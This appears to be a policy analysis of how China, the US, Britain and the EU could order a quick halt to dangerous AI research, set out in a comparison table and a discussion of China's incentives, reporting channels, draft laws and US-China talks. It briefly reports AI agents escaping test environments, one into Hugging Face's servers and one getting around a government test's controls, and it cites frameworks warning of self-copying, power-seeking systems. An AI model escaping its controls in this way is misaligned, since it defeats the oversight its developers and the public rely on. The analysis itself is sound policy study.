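The table compares the main ways to order a quick halt. It separates China's formal penalties from its private instructions because their legal limits differ so much.

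| | China: formal suspension | China: private instruction | US: export control letter | Britain: emergency regulations | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The responsible ministry or local agency | Often nobody | Commerce Department | The King, or a senior minister if delay would be serious | European Commission |
| What officials must show | A breach of a particular law | Nothing in practice | A security risk linked to foreign access | An emergency and an urgent need for new powers | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
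| Time to effect | More than a week if the company demands a hearing | Hours | Hours | Hours or a day | Probably weeks or months |
| Expiry | Depends on the order | None | None | 30 days, or 7 days after reaching Parliament without approval | Depends on the decision |
| Legislative control | Weak | None visible | Questions, hearings and new laws | Both houses must approve | Questions, but no vote on each decision |
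| Court review | Available for most penalties, but rarely used by large firms | Very unlikely | Limited mainly to constitutional claims and clear excess of power | Full, including human rights | Full, in the EU courts |
| Compensation | Direct losses, if the order was unlawful | None in practice | Unlikely | Depends on the regulations | Only for a serious breach of EU law |
| Reach into unreleased research | Yes, if the research breaks the law in question | Yes | Mainly through foreign staff | Yes, if the regulations ban it | Very little |

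## Whether Beijing would use these powers on AI research

No public record shows a Chinese authority ordering an AI lab to stop research because the research was dangerous. Officials could give such an order within hours through a private instruction. But China's leaders also want the country's AI industry to grow quickly and catch up with its American rivals. Before stopping a dangerous project, they would have to find out about it and decide that stopping it mattered more than those goals.

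### Why Beijing might hold back

The State Council's 2017 AI plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 added targets for use, including more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. An official who halted a leading lab might appear to be working against both policies. A halt to automated AI research would set back the AI Plus policy much less than a halt to AI services, because companies could meet much of the adoption target with existing models.

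Angela Zhang explains the government's restraint in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state supports them. The government makes policy for the industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little reason to regulate strictly. American chip controls and the economic slump that began in early 2023 gave it even less reason to do so.

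In Zhang's account, this leniency is conditional. She wrote that problems such as job losses and misinformation had not yet become immediate threats to social and political stability. She also warned that lenient rules could fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. She found that Beijing's crackdowns on technology platforms came late and were severe. If it regulates AI the same way, it will probably wait too long and then go further than it needs to.

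Rivalry with the United States is probably Beijing's strongest reason not to use these powers. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are trying to catch up with American labs on AI that improves itself. When Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*. That month China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials who share that fear may want better Chinese models for defence.

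But China could stop one dangerous project without losing the AI race. If officials halted automated research at one lab, other Chinese labs could continue theirs, and the lab's own engineers could work on other methods. The rivalry argument is much stronger against a halt at every Chinese lab. It also depends on the project being useful to China, and a system that its developers can't control may not be useful.

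Shanghai and Shenzhen both passed regulations in 2022 to promote the AI industry, and Shanghai's provides for a list of minor violations that officials will not punish. In the central government, the NDRC and MIIT are responsible for industrial growth, while the CAC and the security ministries focus more on political content and attacks on networks. Disagreement between these agencies could therefore stall a proposal to stop a research programme. Provinces and ministries can delay an order, but they are unlikely to resist one that the top leadership clearly supports.

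### Why Beijing might act

Xi Jinping has spoken about AI risk several times. In April 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group below its Standing Committee, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI should "always remain under human control" and again called for risk awareness.

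China's new national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents in February, so some of the emergency preparation Xi called for in his April speech had already begun. But at the April session Xi also urged the country to master advanced chips and basic software and to become self-reliant in AI. He asked officials to prepare for accidents and to develop AI faster, but did not tell them which should take priority if the two conflicted.

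Chinese regulators have taken the risk of losing control of AI seriously for some time. The CAC guided the first national AI safety framework, released in September 2024, which warned that a future system might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. A later framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), which comes close to describing automated AI research.

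The frameworks are guidance and create no power to stop a lab. Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are more specific, and call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times reported that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines direct how labs build agents but do not tell them to stop.

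On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing growth in ability, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

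The essay is good evidence that the danger is now a respectable subject in senior Party publications, but weaker evidence that a halt is coming. Its proposals include monitoring, early warning, emergency response and firm safety limits, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. It contains no call for any lab to slow down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

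After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a July commentary on the journal's website said more directly that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI (钟言, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). The commentary blamed the accident partly on America's market-led approach and asked leading companies to proceed prudently. An accident abroad can thus both strengthen the case for Chinese safety rules and let Beijing present its own approach as the safer one.

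The campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2022 shows that China's leaders will accept large economic losses when they think private firms have become a problem. The campaign reached well beyond Ant Group, and Zhang writes that Chinese regulators brought cases and imposed penalties much faster than American or European ones. Officials also acted quickly against early chatbots. Zhang cites a report that Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store in 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect.

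However, the campaign mainly hit consumer internet services, finance and tutoring, while the state kept supporting chips and other strategic technologies. The state now favours AI labs too. In February 2025 Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Jack Ma also attended, which many people read as a sign that the campaign was over. Leaders also remember the damage the campaign did. Zhang found that its unpredictable penalties frightened investors away from consumer technology.

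This evidence suggests that Beijing would be more willing to direct automated AI research than to stop it. It might demand more tests, a human check on each large training run or an emergency plan. A halt seems most likely after an accident that harmed people in China, or if leaders came to believe a system threatened the Party's control. They would probably halt work at one lab first. A general halt based only on forecasts would be a much bigger departure from how they have treated AI so far.

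### What officials would know

Chinese labs are open about their interest in AI that improves itself. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu, sees it as a critical route to AI with general human-level abilities and a source of new risks for human oversight. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reported. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage path towards such systems, which CNA described in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

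Officials can therefore easily learn what labs hope to build, but it is harder to learn how far they have got. To judge whether a lab is approaching a dangerous level of automation, officials would need to know how much of the research AI does, how much computing power it uses, how often engineers reject its decisions and whether progress is speeding up.

No published Chinese rule appears to require labs to report any of this. The table shows what officials might learn from the existing channels.

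| Source | When officials receive it | What it might show about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident report | After a sufficiently serious incident | That an agent caused harm, but not how fast research was moving |
| Ethics registration | After approval of a project on the re-examination list | The project's aims and risks, if the list covers it |
| Model registration | Before a public launch | Training data and content tests for the product |
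| Safety commitments | When a company chooses to publish | Its safety procedures and perhaps some test results |
| Outside evaluation | When a developer commissions one or testers can reach the model | The abilities of the model tested |

CAC rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. If a lab's agent escaped a test and disrupted a hospital's network, the lab would probably have to report it. If the same agent cut the time needed to develop a new model from six months to two, the lab would not have to report it, because the agent had not damaged any network or data.

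In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Officials could ask a company whether it had kept these promises, but the promises do not oblige it to give regulators ongoing reports on its research.

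Zhipu went further at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Along with American and other companies, it agreed to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. But Zhipu would decide where to set the limits and when a model had crossed them, and no Chinese law makes the promise binding.

Outside tests can give more useful evidence. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an evaluation of seven kinds of frontier risk, including uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. None of the models the laboratory tested crossed its red lines. China therefore has researchers who know how to look for the danger, but they tested models available at the time, so their result is little help in judging a system that a lab built in late 2026 and kept for its own staff.

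One of the clearest warnings about a Chinese model came in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors and provide for outside testing of open models, according to The Straits Times, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

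Officials could ask a lab directly, but they would have to know what to ask. A founder could truthfully answer that engineers still approve every training run, even if the approval is a formality. Local officials who want a lab to succeed may also have little reason to press for details or send bad news to Beijing.

A reporting rule could help. A California law passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A Chinese version could add figures on computing power, human approvals and experiments started by AI agents. Companies could still make the figures look harmless, but inspectors could compare them with the lab's computing records. Without such a rule, Beijing might not learn about a dangerous research system until it caused an accident.

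### The planned AI law

A general AI law would be the obvious place for such a duty. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The 2025 plan dropped that item and referred more generally to legislation for the healthy development of AI. In March 2026, Justice Minister He Rong promised to speed up research on AI legislation.

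On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, but gave no date. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government also planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI.

The phrase "whole life cycle" could matter a great deal for research because, read broadly, it would cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The 2023 generative AI measures largely leave training and internal use unregulated. But standards can call for a lab to test a model during training without giving anyone the power to stop the run. Lawmakers would have to write that power into the law and specify who could use it and on what evidence.

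The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft, one of several versions scholars have proposed, would require a company to get a licence to research, develop or provide any AI on a "negative list". If the list included systems that automate AI research, a lab would need a licence to research or develop one even if it never planned to sell it.

Such a permit would give officials the general powers in China's Administrative Licensing Law. They must stop activities that lack a required permit. They can withdraw a valid permit if circumstances have changed significantly and the public interest requires it, but they must then compensate the holder for property losses. Officials could therefore refuse a dangerous project at the start or halt it later if new evidence appeared. No existing AI rule gives them such a clear way to do this.

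Another group of scholars published a different draft in March 2024. It gives developers of "critical AI", which includes general-purpose models above certain levels of computing power, size or use, stricter duties to manage and assess risks. Officials would learn more about the largest models without making every project wait for permission. But they might miss automated research that uses many small experiments and no single large model. Scholars at Zhejiang University added their own draft in October 2026.

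None of these drafts binds the government, but they show the choice lawmakers face between permits and reporting duties. Permits would give officials the most control over research, but the government would need enough experts to judge applications, and slow reviews could delay ordinary work. Reporting duties would cost companies less, but officials would have to rely on other laws to halt research. Given how carefully Beijing has protected the industry's growth, a law with reporting and testing duties seems more likely than one that requires permits for most frontier research.

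### Talks with the United States

Beijing's rules may also depend on what it agrees with Washington. In September 2026 the two governments discussed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

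The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

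Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

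An incident line between China and the US does not oblige either country to stop research. It could still lead Beijing to learn more about accidents at its labs, because Chinese officials can't warn Washington about an accident that a lab has not reported to them. To use the line well, they would need a domestic rule on which AI incidents labs must report and how quickly. They might also hesitate to use it, even if a warning could prevent a wider disaster, because it would tell a rival which lab had failed and perhaps which method it was using. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names mistrust and competition as the main obstacles.

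### Whether a mutual pause would change Beijing's incentives

Many Americans who worry about AI argue that their country should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026) sets out this reasoning in *How China Thinks About AI*. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. If each government is waiting for the other, an agreement to pause together would remove much of each one's reason to continue.

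The terms of an agreement to pause AI research would matter to Beijing as much as the principle of pausing. Suppose China's best lab is six months behind its American rival. If both countries stopped for a year, China would still be six months behind at the end and would have lost a year in which it hoped to catch up. If the agreement instead banned only systems more capable than the best American one, Chinese labs could keep working until they reached the same level. Beijing would therefore have good reason to prefer a limit on capability, while Washington would have good reason to prefer a full pause.

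Chinese labs have less computing power, so Beijing might ask Washington to relax its chip export controls in return for a pause. American officials would fear that China would use the new chips to race ahead when the pause ended. Washington's latest chip restrictions came in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw them as a test of the improved relations.

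Even during a mutual pause with the United States, China would have domestic reasons not to halt AI research, since provinces would still want jobs and tax revenue and investors would still expect new models. But leaders could overrule these interests more easily if they did not also fear losing to the United States. A mutual pause would therefore probably make Beijing more likely to order a halt, particularly a narrow one on AI agents that design their own successors.

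In a mutual pause, each side would have to believe that the other had stopped. Beijing could reasonably doubt an American promise if no law let the president halt training across the industry. Chinese leaders could probably stop their main labs with a few private instructions, but Washington would doubt a pause that rested on orders it could not read or check. To make a pause credible abroad, Beijing would have to publish the rule and let inspectors see how labs were using their chips. It would then lose much of the secrecy and discretion that make its informal powers useful at home.
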